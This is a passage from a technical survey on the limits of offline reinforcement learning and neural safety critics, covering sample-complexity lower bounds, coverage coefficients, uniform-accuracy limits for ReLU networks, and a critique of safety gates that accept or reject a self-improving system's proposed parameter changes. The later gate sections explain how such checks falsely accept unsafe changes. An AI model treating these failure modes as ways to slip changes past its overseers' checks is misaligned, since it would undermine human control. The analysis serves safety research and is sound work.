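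Failing to learn about B may seem unsurprising when the log leaves it out, and the earlier theorems give no guarantee here because the concentrability coefficient C is infinite. But other reasonable checks would pass. The mean squared feature in the log is γ², or 0.98, and the largest possible value is 1. In ordinary regression, where each record includes the correct answer, that much coverage would determine w from a single record. A test of the residual on fresh data from the same source would also pass. Such a log is easy to produce by accident, for example if an operator takes over and stops recording whenever the system reaches B.

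Amortila and colleagues extend the example to a choice between actions by adding a second action in state A that leads to a third state, also absent from the log. However many times the log contains both actions, each action's value could still be anything from zero to nearly the maximum, so no method can tell from this log which action is safe.

### Errors that multiply at every step

The two-state example simplifies an earlier theorem about runs of a fixed length H. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show that estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples. This holds even when every policy's value function is a weighted sum of d known features and the log covers those features as evenly as possible. Coverage is most even when the smallest eigenvalue of the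 features' second-moment matrix is 1/d, the maximum for feature vectors of length at most 1.

Each step of their construction has d/2 ordinary states, which the log covers, and one special state, which it omits. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary states' feature vectors divided by √(d/2), so if every ordinary state has value v, the special state has value √(d/2) × v. One action leads from each ordinary state to the next step's special state, so a value at the end of the run grows by a factor of √(d/2) with each step back toward the start. At the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or (d/2)^(−H/2). The starting value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

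With 20 features and 20 steps, the average reward is either 0 or 10⁻¹⁰. Telling these apart takes on the order of 10²⁰ samples. A robot recording 50 samples a second would need about 60 billion years to collect that many, even though 20 steps at that rate last less than half a second.

The special states are missing from the log, so C is infinite in this example too. Wang and colleagues also show when ordinary least-squares fitting works. Their bound on the squared error contains a product of H factors, one per step. Each factor measures how far the features one step ahead depart from those in the log. If each factor is 1.05, the product over 20 steps is about 2.7, but if each is 2, it is about a million. Completeness removes the exponential growth without requiring the factors to be close to 1.

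### The best log anyone could choose in advance

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that failures like these can occur even when the designer chooses the data. The designer knows the features and the list of possible systems, and picks any set of state-action pairs before seeing results. For each pair, the designer then learns the exact reward and transition probabilities, which is equivalent to having infinite data there. In the worst case, the number of pairs needed still grows exponentially with the number of features d, roughly as (1/(1 − γ))^d.

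The cause is the same cancellation as in the two-state example. In ordinary regression, a record gives information about the features of the state it describes, but a Bellman equation gives information only about those features minus γ times the features of the next state. For state A this difference is γ − γ × 1, which is zero. With many features, the next states can cancel a direction of the feature space, and which direction they cancel depends on the unknown system. Only points in a small region at the edge of the space are sure to avoid this cancellation. There are exponentially many such regions, and the log must contain a point in every one.

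One of Zanette's proofs uses a choice between an action with a known reward of ½ and a continuous range of other actions. In one version of the system, the other actions earn nothing. In another, those close to a hidden direction earn more than ½. With d = 21 and γ = 0.99, the theorem's formula requires a log fixed in advance to contain more than 200 billion points. A learner that can experiment and gets exact feedback needs 22 trials. It tries 21 actions, works out the hidden direction from the transition probabilities, and then tries the action in that direction.

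An analyst with a modest log could do the same calculation and learn exactly where information is missing, but would still need one more trial to get it. This favours certification procedures that alternate between analysis and targeted data collection over those that rely on a single fixed log.

### A log that covers too much

All the examples so far have an infinite C. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that even a small C combined with realizability would not be enough. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their example has two actions and a class F of only two functions. F contains the true value function of every policy, and C is at most 16 for every policy.

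Translated into costs, the system works as follows. From the start, action 1 carries a known 3/8 risk of permanent failure. Action 2 leads to one of a large number of intermediate states, chosen at random, and from there to failure or safety. Some of the intermediate states can never follow action 2, and no policy can reach them, but the log includes them anyway. They lead either to safety or to a state Z, which the log omits. The cost of Z is set so that every intermediate state has the same value, which means that the value function gives no clue about which ones are reachable. The designer has to decide which of two systems produced the log:

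| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to failure | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged transitions from intermediate states that end in failure | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged transitions from intermediate states that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Logged transitions from intermediate states that end in safety | 1/2 | 1/2 |

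Action 2 is the safer choice in system 1 and the more dangerous one in system 2, but the last three rows are identical for both systems. The difference starts to show in the log only when the same intermediate state appears more than once, which is rare if there are many such states. Foster and colleagues prove that with S states and at most (S − 5)^(1/3)/20 transitions, every method has an expected loss in at least one system of this kind equivalent to choosing the wrong action a quarter of the time.

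With a trillion states, this limit is only 500 transitions, which a robot could record in ten seconds, but how the limit grows with S matters more than this number. Under completeness, the amount of data that suffices depends on C and on the size of F but not on S. Here the requirement grows without bound as S increases, even though C and F stay fixed. With 10⁵⁸ states, the figure from the coarse grid for the humanoid, the limit is about 10¹⁸ transitions, or nearly 700 million years of recording.

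Foster and colleagues call the cause *over-coverage*. C rises when data are missing but not when the log contains irrelevant data. If this log contained only reachable states, the share leading to failure would be either 1/4 or 1/2, and a few dozen transitions would usually be enough to tell which. Real logs can have the same fault when designers pool data from several machines, or place a robot by hand in positions it would never reach on its own. The theorem shows that a small C cannot replace completeness. It does not show that varied data usually do harm, and in Zhang and colleagues' braking task, removing some of the varied data made the filter worse.

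Completeness fails badly here. Applying the Bellman operator to one of the two functions gives a result that depends on which intermediate states are reachable, so a complete class needs a separate function for every possible set of reachable states. With 100 intermediate states, half of them reachable, there are about 10²⁹ such sets. The logarithm of the size of a complete F therefore grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the amount of data the earlier theorem requires.

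The example also depends on randomness. Foster and colleagues point out that realizability and a finite C are sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, because the noise that complicates the residual disappears. Many machines are nearly deterministic when described in full. But if a critic receives only part of the state, the dynamics still appear random, as they would with the hidden block in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

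Stronger coverage can also make estimation possible. Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability is enough if no state is more than a fixed number of times as likely to follow any state and action as it is to appear in the log. This condition excludes both the two-state example and Foster and colleagues' first example, because B and Z can follow logged states but are not in the log. In large systems, the fixed number can be very large. If some action always leads to the same state, and the log spreads its data evenly over a million states, that state is a million times as likely after the action as it is in the log.

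### Logs of complete runs

A log that comes only from running policies contains no unreachable states. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, where the data are a mixture of what policies visit at particular steps. Their construction replaces the unreachable states of the first example with states that lead to another layer of the same puzzle, and repeats this for many layers. The only state that would reveal the answer is at the end, which policies reach so rarely that the state almost never appears in the log.

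The number of samples required is at least a constant times the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)). The 2^(C/32) term makes this theorem weaker than the first theorem. It is only 4 at C = 64 and about 9 at C = 100, but about a million at C = 640 and about 2.5 billion at C = 1,000. The theorem therefore gives almost no constraint for a well-covered system and matters mainly when coverage is already poor.

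It also left a gap, because the data come from the beginning of each run and never cover a whole run. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap for evaluating a given policy. Its example has two actions, two candidate functions and a log of complete runs from a single policy. C grows only as H³, where H is the length of a run, but the number of runs required still grows exponentially with H.

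Jia and colleagues trace the difficulty to states that receive the same value from every function in the class F. If the state space is so large that almost no state appears twice in the log, a method has no basis for treating two such states differently and can only merge them and use their combined statistics. They therefore define an *aggregated* concentrability coefficient, which compares the log with the behaviour that the policy would appear to have in the merged system.

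A small system shows how far the two coefficients can diverge. It has three states at each step, and F does not distinguish states 1 and 2. The policy under evaluation moves from 1 to 2, then to 3, and stays there, so it leaves this pair within two steps. The policy that produced the log usually takes another action, which moves half of the runs still in the pair to state 3 at each step. In the log, state 1 remains much more common than state 2. Since the evaluated policy moves from state 1 to state 2, also in the pair, the merged statistics suggest that it nearly always stays in the pair.

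In runs of 50 steps, or one second on the humanoid, the evaluated policy appears to have at least a 49/52 chance per step of staying in the pair. It therefore appears to have at least a 2.5% chance of still being there at the end, although the true chance is zero. The logged policy is in the pair at the end of fewer than one in 10¹⁵ runs, so the aggregated coefficient can exceed 10¹³, while H³ is only 125,000.

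Complete runs show which states follow which over several steps, and in the basic construction this is enough to reveal the answer. Jia and colleagues prevent this by adding many intermediate steps at which one of the actions replaces the current state with a random draw from the log's distribution. The logged policy takes that action half the time, so the later part of a run almost certainly contains no trace of the earlier part. Few real machines behave like this. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on recording complete runs, but such recordings can still help with a particular system.

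Jia and colleagues also prove that a method that merges indistinguishable states needs at most a constant times C̄H⁶ ln(|F|/δ)/ε⁴ samples, where C̄ is the aggregated coefficient and ε is the allowed error. This can be better than the usual bound, since C̄ is 1 if F treats all states alike. But with H = 50, ε = 0.05 and C̄ = 1, the formula still gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ln(|F|/δ).

### When the function class is almost right

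Neural networks rarely contain the true value function exactly, so the size of the resulting error matters. In ordinary regression with enough data, a method can do as well as the best function in its class. The *approximation factor* is the ratio between a method's error and that best possible error, so here it is 1. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, worked out the smallest factor that any method can guarantee when learning long-term values from unlimited logged data. They consider critics that are weighted sums of features. For the worst-case error at γ = 0.99, their theorems give these values:

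| States in the log | What the method observes | Smallest factor it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All | Full state | 1 |
| All | Features only | 200 |
| Some, σ = 0.01 | Either | 99.5 to 200 |
| Some, σ = 0.001 | Either | 990.5 to 1,991 |
| Some, σ = 0 | Either | No finite factor |

Here σ is the smallest singular value of a matrix that summarises how strongly the logged Bellman equations constrain the weights. In the two-state example, σ = γ × (γ − γ × 1) = 0. The factor of 200 in the second row is 2/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.99, and it rises to 2,000 at γ = 0.999.

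The second row is the most relevant to a critic whose input is camera images or a compressed representation. In one example, a machine has a hidden fault that incurs a cost of 0.005 per step forever. The state just before the fault has zero cost and always leads to it. The true values are 0.5 for the fault and 0.495 for the state before it. The two states look identical to the critic, so its best possible estimate for both is 0.4975, which is wrong by only 0.0025. If 99% of the logged transitions start in the state before the fault, the log contains the same input in every transition and a cost of 0.005 in 1% of them.

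A different machine, with a single state and a 1% chance of that cost at every step, would produce the same log. Its true value is 0.005. A method that gets the single-state machine right is wrong about the faulty one by 0.495, which is 198 times the smallest possible error. A method that hedges by answering 0.2525 is wrong by 0.2475 in both cases. The loss of accuracy extends beyond rare states. Averaged over the log's own distribution, the first method's error is nearly 1,000 times the smallest possible one, and this factor grows without limit as the faulty state becomes rarer in the log.

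If a designer needs a worst-case error of at most 0.05, a factor of 200 means that the class must contain a function within 0.00025 of the true values everywhere. Nobody can confirm this from the log, since the true values are unknown. The factors describe the worst system of each type, and the factor for a typical system may be much smaller. The first row shows that, with unlimited data, the problem disappears if the critic observes the full state and the log contains every state.

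### From small errors to bad decisions

The results above concern estimates, but a designer usually cares about the policy that relies on them. A policy's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best policy available. Suppose a policy makes a single choice among several actions, using a critic whose root-mean-square error on the log is r, and the rarest action makes up a fraction m of the log. The error on any one action is then at most r/√m, so choosing the action with the best estimate gives a regret of at most 2r/√m. With m = 0.01 and r = 0.001, this bound is 0.02.

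This works only if the log is fixed before r is chosen. For any fixed r, however small, there are logs in which an action is so rare that the critic can be completely wrong about it and still have test error within r. A policy that relies on the critic's estimates may then choose that action every time. A requirement on test error alone therefore puts no limit on regret.

Small departures from completeness can also cause much larger losses in policy value. In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) define ε as how far the Bellman operator can take a function outside the class. When the log covers a comparison policy well, their algorithm finds a policy whose value falls short of the comparison policy's by an amount proportional to √ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data. They also prove that no method can improve on the √ε dependence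 in general, even with two features and two steps. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.0001 can mean a shortfall of 0.01.

Golowich and Moitra's proof starts from two actions whose second features are almost equal and whose first features are +1 and −1. The logged data are enough to establish that the second feature is valuable, but not whether the first helps or harms. A policy that follows the data picks the action with the slightly larger second feature and gains about ε. The first feature then adds or subtracts 1, depending on the unknown sign of its effect. Choosing at random would avoid this, but the full construction adds states where the second features differ by more, up to about √ε, and choosing at random there gives up a real benefit. The proof uses a comparison policy that is not the best possible one, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the square root is also unavoidable against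 the best possible policy.

### Simulators and new trials

Many of these examples no longer hold if an experimenter can run new trials. In Foster and colleagues' system, the experimenter can take each action many times from the starting state and compare the failure rates. By a standard inequality, about 740 runs are enough to estimate one policy's failure probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. Like the earlier guarantees on average cost, this estimate does not bound the error at each state, as a gate requires.

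A simulator can supply more than logged data because it can start a run from any state and follow it to the end. The outcome is a direct sample of the true value, so the cancellation between a state and its successor does not arise. Foster and colleagues note that, with this access, a small C is sufficient if F contains the value function of every policy. Zanette describes a similar result for weighted sums of features, where the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d and 1/(1 − γ).

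It matters that the condition covers every policy. If only the best policy's value function is a weighted sum of the features, finding a good policy can take a number of samples exponential in d, even with a simulator. Weisz and colleagues proved this in 2020, in a theorem cited in Wang, Wang and Kakade's *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*. The result affects critics that estimate the outcome of acting as safely as possible, like the one in *Safe Score Matching*, more than critics that evaluate one fixed policy.

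Relying on a simulator also requires showing that the simulator is accurate. Trials on the real machine have a different drawback. In the two-state example, the machine must enter B for anyone to learn B's cost. If B is the kind of state the gate exists to prevent, a careful operator will be least willing to collect the missing data.

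## Lower bounds on uniform accuracy and on imperfect gates

A simulator that returned the exact true value at any state and action the designer queried would remove the obstacles in the previous section. The designer might still be unable to guarantee a small worst-case error, because the function may take unexpected values between the queried points.

### A spike between the samples

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, work out how many such queries a guarantee needs. They assume that the true function is itself a ReLU network, which alternates weighted sums with a step that replaces negative numbers by zero. The network has d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers of width up to 3d, and no weight larger than c. The learner knows all this, has unlimited computing power and may choose each query in light of the earlier answers.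 To guarantee an error of at most e at every input, the learner still needs at least

(c^L × (3d)^(L−2) / (512e))^d samples.

For d = 15, c = 2, L = 7 and e = 1/1024, the expression in brackets is about 4.7 × 10¹⁰, and its fifteenth power is about 10¹⁶⁰. The network has only about 11,000 weights.

The proof hides a narrow spike where the learner has not looked:

1. A small ReLU network can equal zero everywhere except in one tiny cube, where it rises to a peak. Extra layers make the peak taller. With weights of 2 and a width of 45, each one can multiply the height by 90.
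2. Divide the input space into more cubes than there are samples. At least one cube then contains no sample.
3. Suppose every query returns 0. The true function may be zero everywhere, or it may have a peak or an equally deep dip in the empty cube. All three possibilities give the same answers.
4. Whatever value the learner assigns to the centre of that cube, it is wrong by at least the height of the peak in one of these cases.

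Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, because you can't tell from a string of zeros where to look next. Choosing them at random doesn't help much either, because if there are at least twice as many cubes as samples, at least half of the cubes contain no sample. For a safety critic, the peak would be a small pocket of dangerous states inside a region that otherwise looks safe.

The bound is very sensitive to the size of the weights. The table uses the same network shape with a target error of 0.05. Its last column gives the number of samples that Berner and colleagues prove is sufficient.

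| Largest weight c | Samples needed, at least | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No constraint | 9 × 10⁸⁰ |
| 0.15 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁹⁹ |
| 0.2 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10¹¹² |
| 1 | 7 × 10¹⁰² | 9 × 10¹⁸⁵ |
| 2 | 3 × 10¹³⁴ | 4 × 10²¹⁷ |

In their experiments, Berner and colleagues start training from random weights no larger than 1 divided by the square root of the width, which is 0.15 for a width of 45. At that size the lower bound still requires more samples than a robot could practically collect, but at 0.1 the bound disappears. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is enormous, and they conjecture that neither is the best possible.

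The theorem rules out a guarantee for a whole region that rests only on samples and the size of the network, but it has little bearing on probabilistic guarantees. The figure of 10¹⁶⁰ is not the number of trials a robot designer needs, because it depends on spikes only about five trillionths as wide as the input range. No sensor could tell whether the robot was inside one, and a policy would almost never enter one by chance.

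### Average error is much easier to control

Missing a narrow spike hardly affects the average error. With 15 inputs, a spike of height 1 inside a cube of side 0.1 occupies 10⁻¹⁵ of the space, so missing it adds at most 0.00000003 to the root-mean-square error under uniform sampling, but the worst-case error is 1. Berner and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with d, at least if computing time is unlimited.

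The same difference shows up in ordinary training. In one of their examples, a network learned a wavy function of a single input from 1,000 samples. Its mean absolute error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as large.

Berner and colleagues also trained "student" networks, in 8,640 runs, to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks from 100 to 100,000 exact samples. They used 40 teachers with one input and 40 with three, and varied the students' width, batch size and random seed. They measured the errors at almost 17 million points and reported results for the hardest teacher under the best training settings. The worst-case error stayed clearly above the average error, and with one input it seemed to stop improving as samples were added. In one run with 100 samples, the largest error was seven times the root-mean-square error because the teacher had spikes between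 the samples.

These teachers were random rather than built to defeat the student, which suggests that spikes also occur outside functions constructed for proofs. But the teachers had only one or three inputs, while a robot has dozens, and the theorem concerns the worst function in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether a typical function is as hard.

Learning a function accurately can take a very large number of samples even when a small network can approximate it well. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) considers functions of d inputs that networks can approximate with an error that falls as fast as any chosen power of the number of weights. The worst-case error that a method can guarantee from n samples still shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d). With 15 inputs, reducing it tenfold takes about 10¹⁵ times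 as many samples. For the root-mean-square error, the limit on the exponent is 1/2 + 1/d, which would allow the same reduction with about 58 times as many. If the input is a whole function, such as a terrain profile, the guaranteed worst-case error shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

### What a known slope can buy

Samples can bound the worst-case error if the designer knows the true function's Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the function can change. Two inputs whose coordinates each differ by at most r have values that differ by at most Kr. If the designer divides the input space into cubes of side 2e/K and samples the centre of each, every input is within e/K of a sample in each coordinate. Using the value at the nearest centre then gives an error of at most e. This takes (K/2e)^d samples.

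By the spike argument, fewer samples are not enough. A spike of height e and slope K fits exactly into one of these cubes, so if one cube has no sample, the error can be e. The sufficient number of samples is therefore also necessary, apart from rounding. With K = 1 and e = 0.05, that number is 10^d, which is 10,000 for four inputs, 10¹⁵ for fifteen and 10⁸⁷ for the humanoid's 87.

Guaranteeing safety alone takes fewer samples, because it requires only an upper bound on danger. If a simulation gives Q = −0.3 at some point and K = 1, then Q is negative at every point less than 0.3 away in each coordinate. A gate that accepts only such points is safe however few samples it has, but with few samples it is less useful. A single sample like this one clears a cube of side 0.6, which is 0.05% of the space with 15 inputs and a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ with 87.

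All of this depends on K, which samples alone cannot determine. The steepest slope between any two samples is only a lower bound on K, because the function could always have a steeper spike between samples. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that unless every input has been sampled, statistics can give a lower confidence bound on K but not an upper one. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) adds that estimating K becomes harder as the number of inputs grows.

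A designer can bound the critic's slope from its weights, and programs that verify particular networks do this kind of calculation. But the error is the difference between the critic and the true value, so its slope depends on both. The true value's slope depends on the machine and its surroundings, so bounding it requires a physical model. An impact or a sudden loss of grip may make that slope unbounded.

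### Targets with known structure

Other kinds of prior knowledge can also rule out the spike. A polynomial of limited degree, for example, cannot stay at zero across a region and then jump in one small cube. Berner and colleagues give the example of a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, which m exact samples determine. Similar results hold for polynomials in many variables with few nonzero terms.

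Networks can take advantage of this. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) describes "practical existence theorems", in which a network imitates a sparse polynomial and training adjusts only its last layer. If the target function is smooth enough, minimising an ordinary regularised loss then gives near-optimal accuracy. Berner and colleagues note that fixing most of the weights in advance is very different from how people normally use deep learning. The designer must also know that the true function has the required structure.

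Under the weaker assumption of ordinary smoothness, the training method matters. Most theory for neural regression covers only average error. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, bounds the worst-case error using a version of adversarial training. The usual version looks for the point near each training input where the network's output differs most from the recorded label, then trains the network to reduce that difference. This trains the network to output the same label at the shifted input even if the true function has a different value there. Imaizumi proves that the resulting bias can persist however much data there is.

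The correction is to shift the label as well as the input. A simpler method, such as nearest-neighbour averaging, first estimates the true function everywhere, and the network then trains to match that estimate at the shifted input. For smooth targets, the worst-case error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. This is the same slow rate that Chen and Qi proved for value functions.

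The guarantee depends largely on two assumptions. The data density must stay above a positive minimum everywhere, as in Chen and Qi's theorem, and the simpler method must already converge in worst-case error at the optimal rate. The network therefore gets its uniform accuracy from the simpler method, and a designer who wanted only the guarantee could use that method alone.

The bound also contains a factor of h^(−d), where h is how far training may shift an input and d is the input's dimension. At h = 1/8, the value Imaizumi uses in simulations, this factor is about two million when d = 7.

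Those simulations used 400 to 1,600 samples and targets with one, two or seven inputs. The corrected method reduced the measured worst-case error steadily in nearly every case, while ordinary least squares improved more slowly or not at all. Imaizumi measured the worst-case error as the maximum over 10,000 random points. With seven inputs, these points are as sparse as a grid with fewer than four points along each axis, so they could easily miss a narrow spike in the error. The experiment supports the choice of training method but does not provide a value of e for the margin rule.

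### False acceptances and useful acceptances

A gate whose critic has no worst-case bound will sometimes be wrong, and a stricter threshold makes it refuse more safe proposals. In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that this tradeoff eventually defeats every gate based on classification, and lists neural safety critics among the affected methods. The setting is a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each change.

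The gate sees some features x of each proposal. Let P⁺(x) and P⁻(x) be the probability densities of those features for safe and unsafe proposals, and let R = P⁺/P⁻. The false acceptance rate δ is the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe proposal. The useful acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a safe one. A simple case of Scrivens's inequality takes three steps:

1. The useful acceptance rate is the integral of P⁺ over the accepted features, which equals the integral of R × P⁻ over the same features.
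2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the integral of R² × P⁻, times the square root of the integral of P⁻, both over the accepted features.
3. Extending the first integral to all features can only increase it. Call its square root C. The second integral is δ, so the useful acceptance rate is at most C√δ.

More generally, Hölder's inequality bounds the useful acceptance rate by Cδ^β for exponents β below 1, where δ is the false acceptance rate and C depends on β. C also depends on how much the features of safe and unsafe proposals overlap, and it is finite only if unsafe proposals sometimes produce the features that safe ones do. If the two sets of features follow normal distributions of equal width whose means are one standard deviation apart, C is about 1.65 for β = 1/2. A false acceptance rate of one in a million then limits the useful acceptance rate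 to about 0.00165.

Scrivens asks for a gate whose false acceptance rates have a finite sum over an endless run, while its useful acceptance rates have an infinite sum. Suppose the gate becomes stricter, with δ = 1/n² at step n. With β = 2/3, the useful acceptance rate is at most C/n^(4/3), so the sum of these rates is finite. The same happens for any schedule that shrinks like n^(−p) with p > 1. Scrivens acknowledges that it need not happen for slower schedules such as 1/(n ln² n).

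The inequality is standard, as Scrivens says, but the requirement on both sums at once is new. This requirement is stronger than the promises most designers make. For example, a rate promise allows a small constant δ forever.

### How far the ceiling depends on overlap

For a fixed number of steps, Scrivens calculates the exact maximum. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best gate accepts proposals for which R exceeds a threshold. With two equal bell curves, this means accepting every score above some cutoff. If the false acceptance rates may add up to 1 over a million steps, the rate per step, δ, is one in a million, and the cutoff is 4.75 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe scores. At a separation of 1, the cutoff is 3.75 standard deviations above the centre of the safe scores, so a safe proposal is accepted with probability 0.000087. This gives about 87 useful acceptances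 in a million steps, which Scrivens compares with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of the safe proposals.

The same formula gives very different results for other separations.

| Separation, in standard deviations | Error rate with the cutoff halfway between the centres | Useful acceptances in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 48% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 31% | 87 |
| 2 | 16% | 2,900 |
| 3 | 7% | 40,000 |
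| 6 | 0.1% | 890,000 |

The critic is wrong almost a third of the time at a separation of 1, so it makes a poor gate, but at a separation of 6 it would beat Scrivens's verifier. For any fixed separation, the share of useful acceptances falls toward zero as the run gets longer, but a deployment may need only a million steps.

The count also assumes the equivalent of one unsafe proposal at every step. If only one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000 limits the expected number of false acceptances to one in a million steps. At a separation of 1, the gate could then accept about 18,000 safe proposals instead of 87.

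Real critics can do better than a separation of 1. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the critic that read the world model's representation had refusal rates that correspond to separations of about 2.4 to 2.6 under the bell-curve formula. At a separation of 2.5, the ceiling for a million steps is about 12,000. The critic with a separate encoder reached about 3.5 at its strictest setting. These calculations extrapolate from an error rate of one in 500 to one in a million, where the curves may have quite different tails.

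### Whether verification escapes

Scrivens's alternative, a *ball verifier*, starts from a parameter setting known to be safe by some margin, such as a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle. If the margin changes by at most K per unit change in the parameters, every setting closer than margin/K is also safe. This is the one-sided use of a known slope described above, applied to parameters instead of states. When the margin and K are correct, the false acceptance rate is exactly zero.

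Scrivens presents this as a structural difference between classification and verification, but a rule that accepts every setting within a certain distance of the safe setting is also a classifier. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule uses different information. The theorem assumes that unsafe proposals can share any feature values that safe ones have, whereas the verifier uses all the parameters, and a correctly drawn ball contains no unsafe settings. A classifier given the distance from the safe setting as a feature could apply the same rule.

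The companion paper *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests 18 classifier gates on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. All of them fail the two conditions. The most flexible gate, a deep network with 100% accuracy on its training data, had false acceptance rates that added up to 52 and useful acceptance rates that added up to 66.

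Some of these gates received all 240 parameters. Safety in this simulation is a fixed function of the parameters, so a perfect classifier exists for these gates. Their failure therefore shows the difficulty of learning a complicated boundary from 1,000 examples and does not follow from the theorem. Any gate with a fixed threshold and a constant false acceptance rate also fails the condition on infinite sums, however good it is. For instance, on artificial data with a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe proposals and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it failed like the others.

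In the same robot task, the ball verifier accepted all 500 proposals with no false acceptances. Every proposal was safe, though, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same result. The proposals were also 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. At that larger size, a typical proposed change is about 21 times as long as the ball's radius, and the verifier accepted none.

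For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates K from the equations of the system. The calculated values are much larger than the slopes observed in tests, so the balls are small. For the largest controller, the radius is 0.024 with the estimated K and 0.00003 with the calculated one. The calculation measures how sensitive the current controller's path is to each parameter. A slope at one setting gives a bound for the whole ball only if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope changes inside it.

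The guarantee can fail when K is estimated. In a simulation of a robot arm with obstacles, one of five runs produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. False acceptances would have been impossible with a correct margin and a valid K.

### Language models and small oracles

For language models, K is only an estimate. Scrivens fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, older model, by training 147,456 added parameters. A model counted as "safe" if its perplexity on held-out text, a standard measure of how badly it predicts that text, was less than twice the fine-tuned model's. Scrivens estimated K from 100 random directions, with a safety factor of 5.

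In that many dimensions, a random direction typically picks up only 1/384 of the slope along any given direction, and the best of 100 random directions picks up about 1/140. A factor of 5 would not make up for a single steep direction that the probes missed. Training steps follow gradients rather than random directions, so they may move straight along such a direction.

The margin of 16.31 and the estimated K of 0.168 imply a safe radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. All 50 random changes within the capped radius were safe, though that result alone is consistent with a failure rate of almost 6% at 95% confidence. Eight of 100 changes outside the capped radius were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within 97 of the starting point, the estimate of K was too low.

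A larger test used 200 steps of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. The ball accepted 158 steps, and the remaining 42 went to a safety oracle, the test that decides what counts as safe (here, ten adversarial prompts). All 42 passed, and Scrivens reports no detected violations. The oracle never checked the other 158, so a violation among them would have gone undetected.

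Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts. The ball accepted 151 steps, and the oracle rejected 20 of the 49 models it checked. The final model also failed, scoring 0.98. Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rate as evidence that the mechanism works with any oracle, but the similarity could equally mean that the ball's decisions have little to do with what the oracle measures.

The radius calculation supports the same conclusion. Scrivens divided a margin of 1.0, the full score, by an estimated Lipschitz constant K of 90.59 to get a radius of 0.011. But if a score of 0.98 is a failure, the margin is at most 0.02, and the radius should be at most 0.00022. Even this smaller radius assumes that the score changes gradually with the parameters. A score that counts passed prompts changes in jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

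## Testing whether the data cover the deployment

To apply the bounds for logged data to a real machine, a designer has to show that the concentrability coefficient C is small. Theoretical papers usually assume this. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) takes an upper bound on C as known, and *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) still assumes coverage. The designer can test some parts of the assumption, but usually only with data from the deployment itself.

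### Why a log does not reveal C

C compares how often the deployed system visits each state and action with how often they appear in the data. A log gives only the frequencies in the data. The deployed system's visits depend on a policy that doesn't exist until training ends, and on how the environment responds to that policy. After training, the designer knows which actions the policy would choose in each state, but not which states those actions lead to.

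Running the policy gives samples of the states it visits. These samples can show that C is large, but they can't show that it is small. Suppose the policy spends a millionth of its time in a state that the log omits. Then C is infinite, but 100,000 independent samples from the deployment would miss this state about 90% of the time.

Such a rare gap may do little harm, so a designer could try to bound its effect instead. Suppose residuals never exceed 1 and the policy spends a fraction η of its discounted time outside a well-covered region. The earlier bound becomes √(C × r² + η)/(1 − γ), where C now describes only the covered region. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 requires η to be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 12 million independent samples, with none outside the region. Consecutive moments of a run are far from independent, so collecting these samples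 could take millions of runs. Estimating the policy's failure probability directly to within 0.05 takes only about 740 runs.

Practitioners can use less demanding indicators. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating density ratios and ridge leverage scores before deployment, and holding back when coverage looks poor. A leverage score measures how unusual an input's features are compared with those in the data. The paper also suggests checking whether Bellman residuals on held-out data grow with the length of the run.

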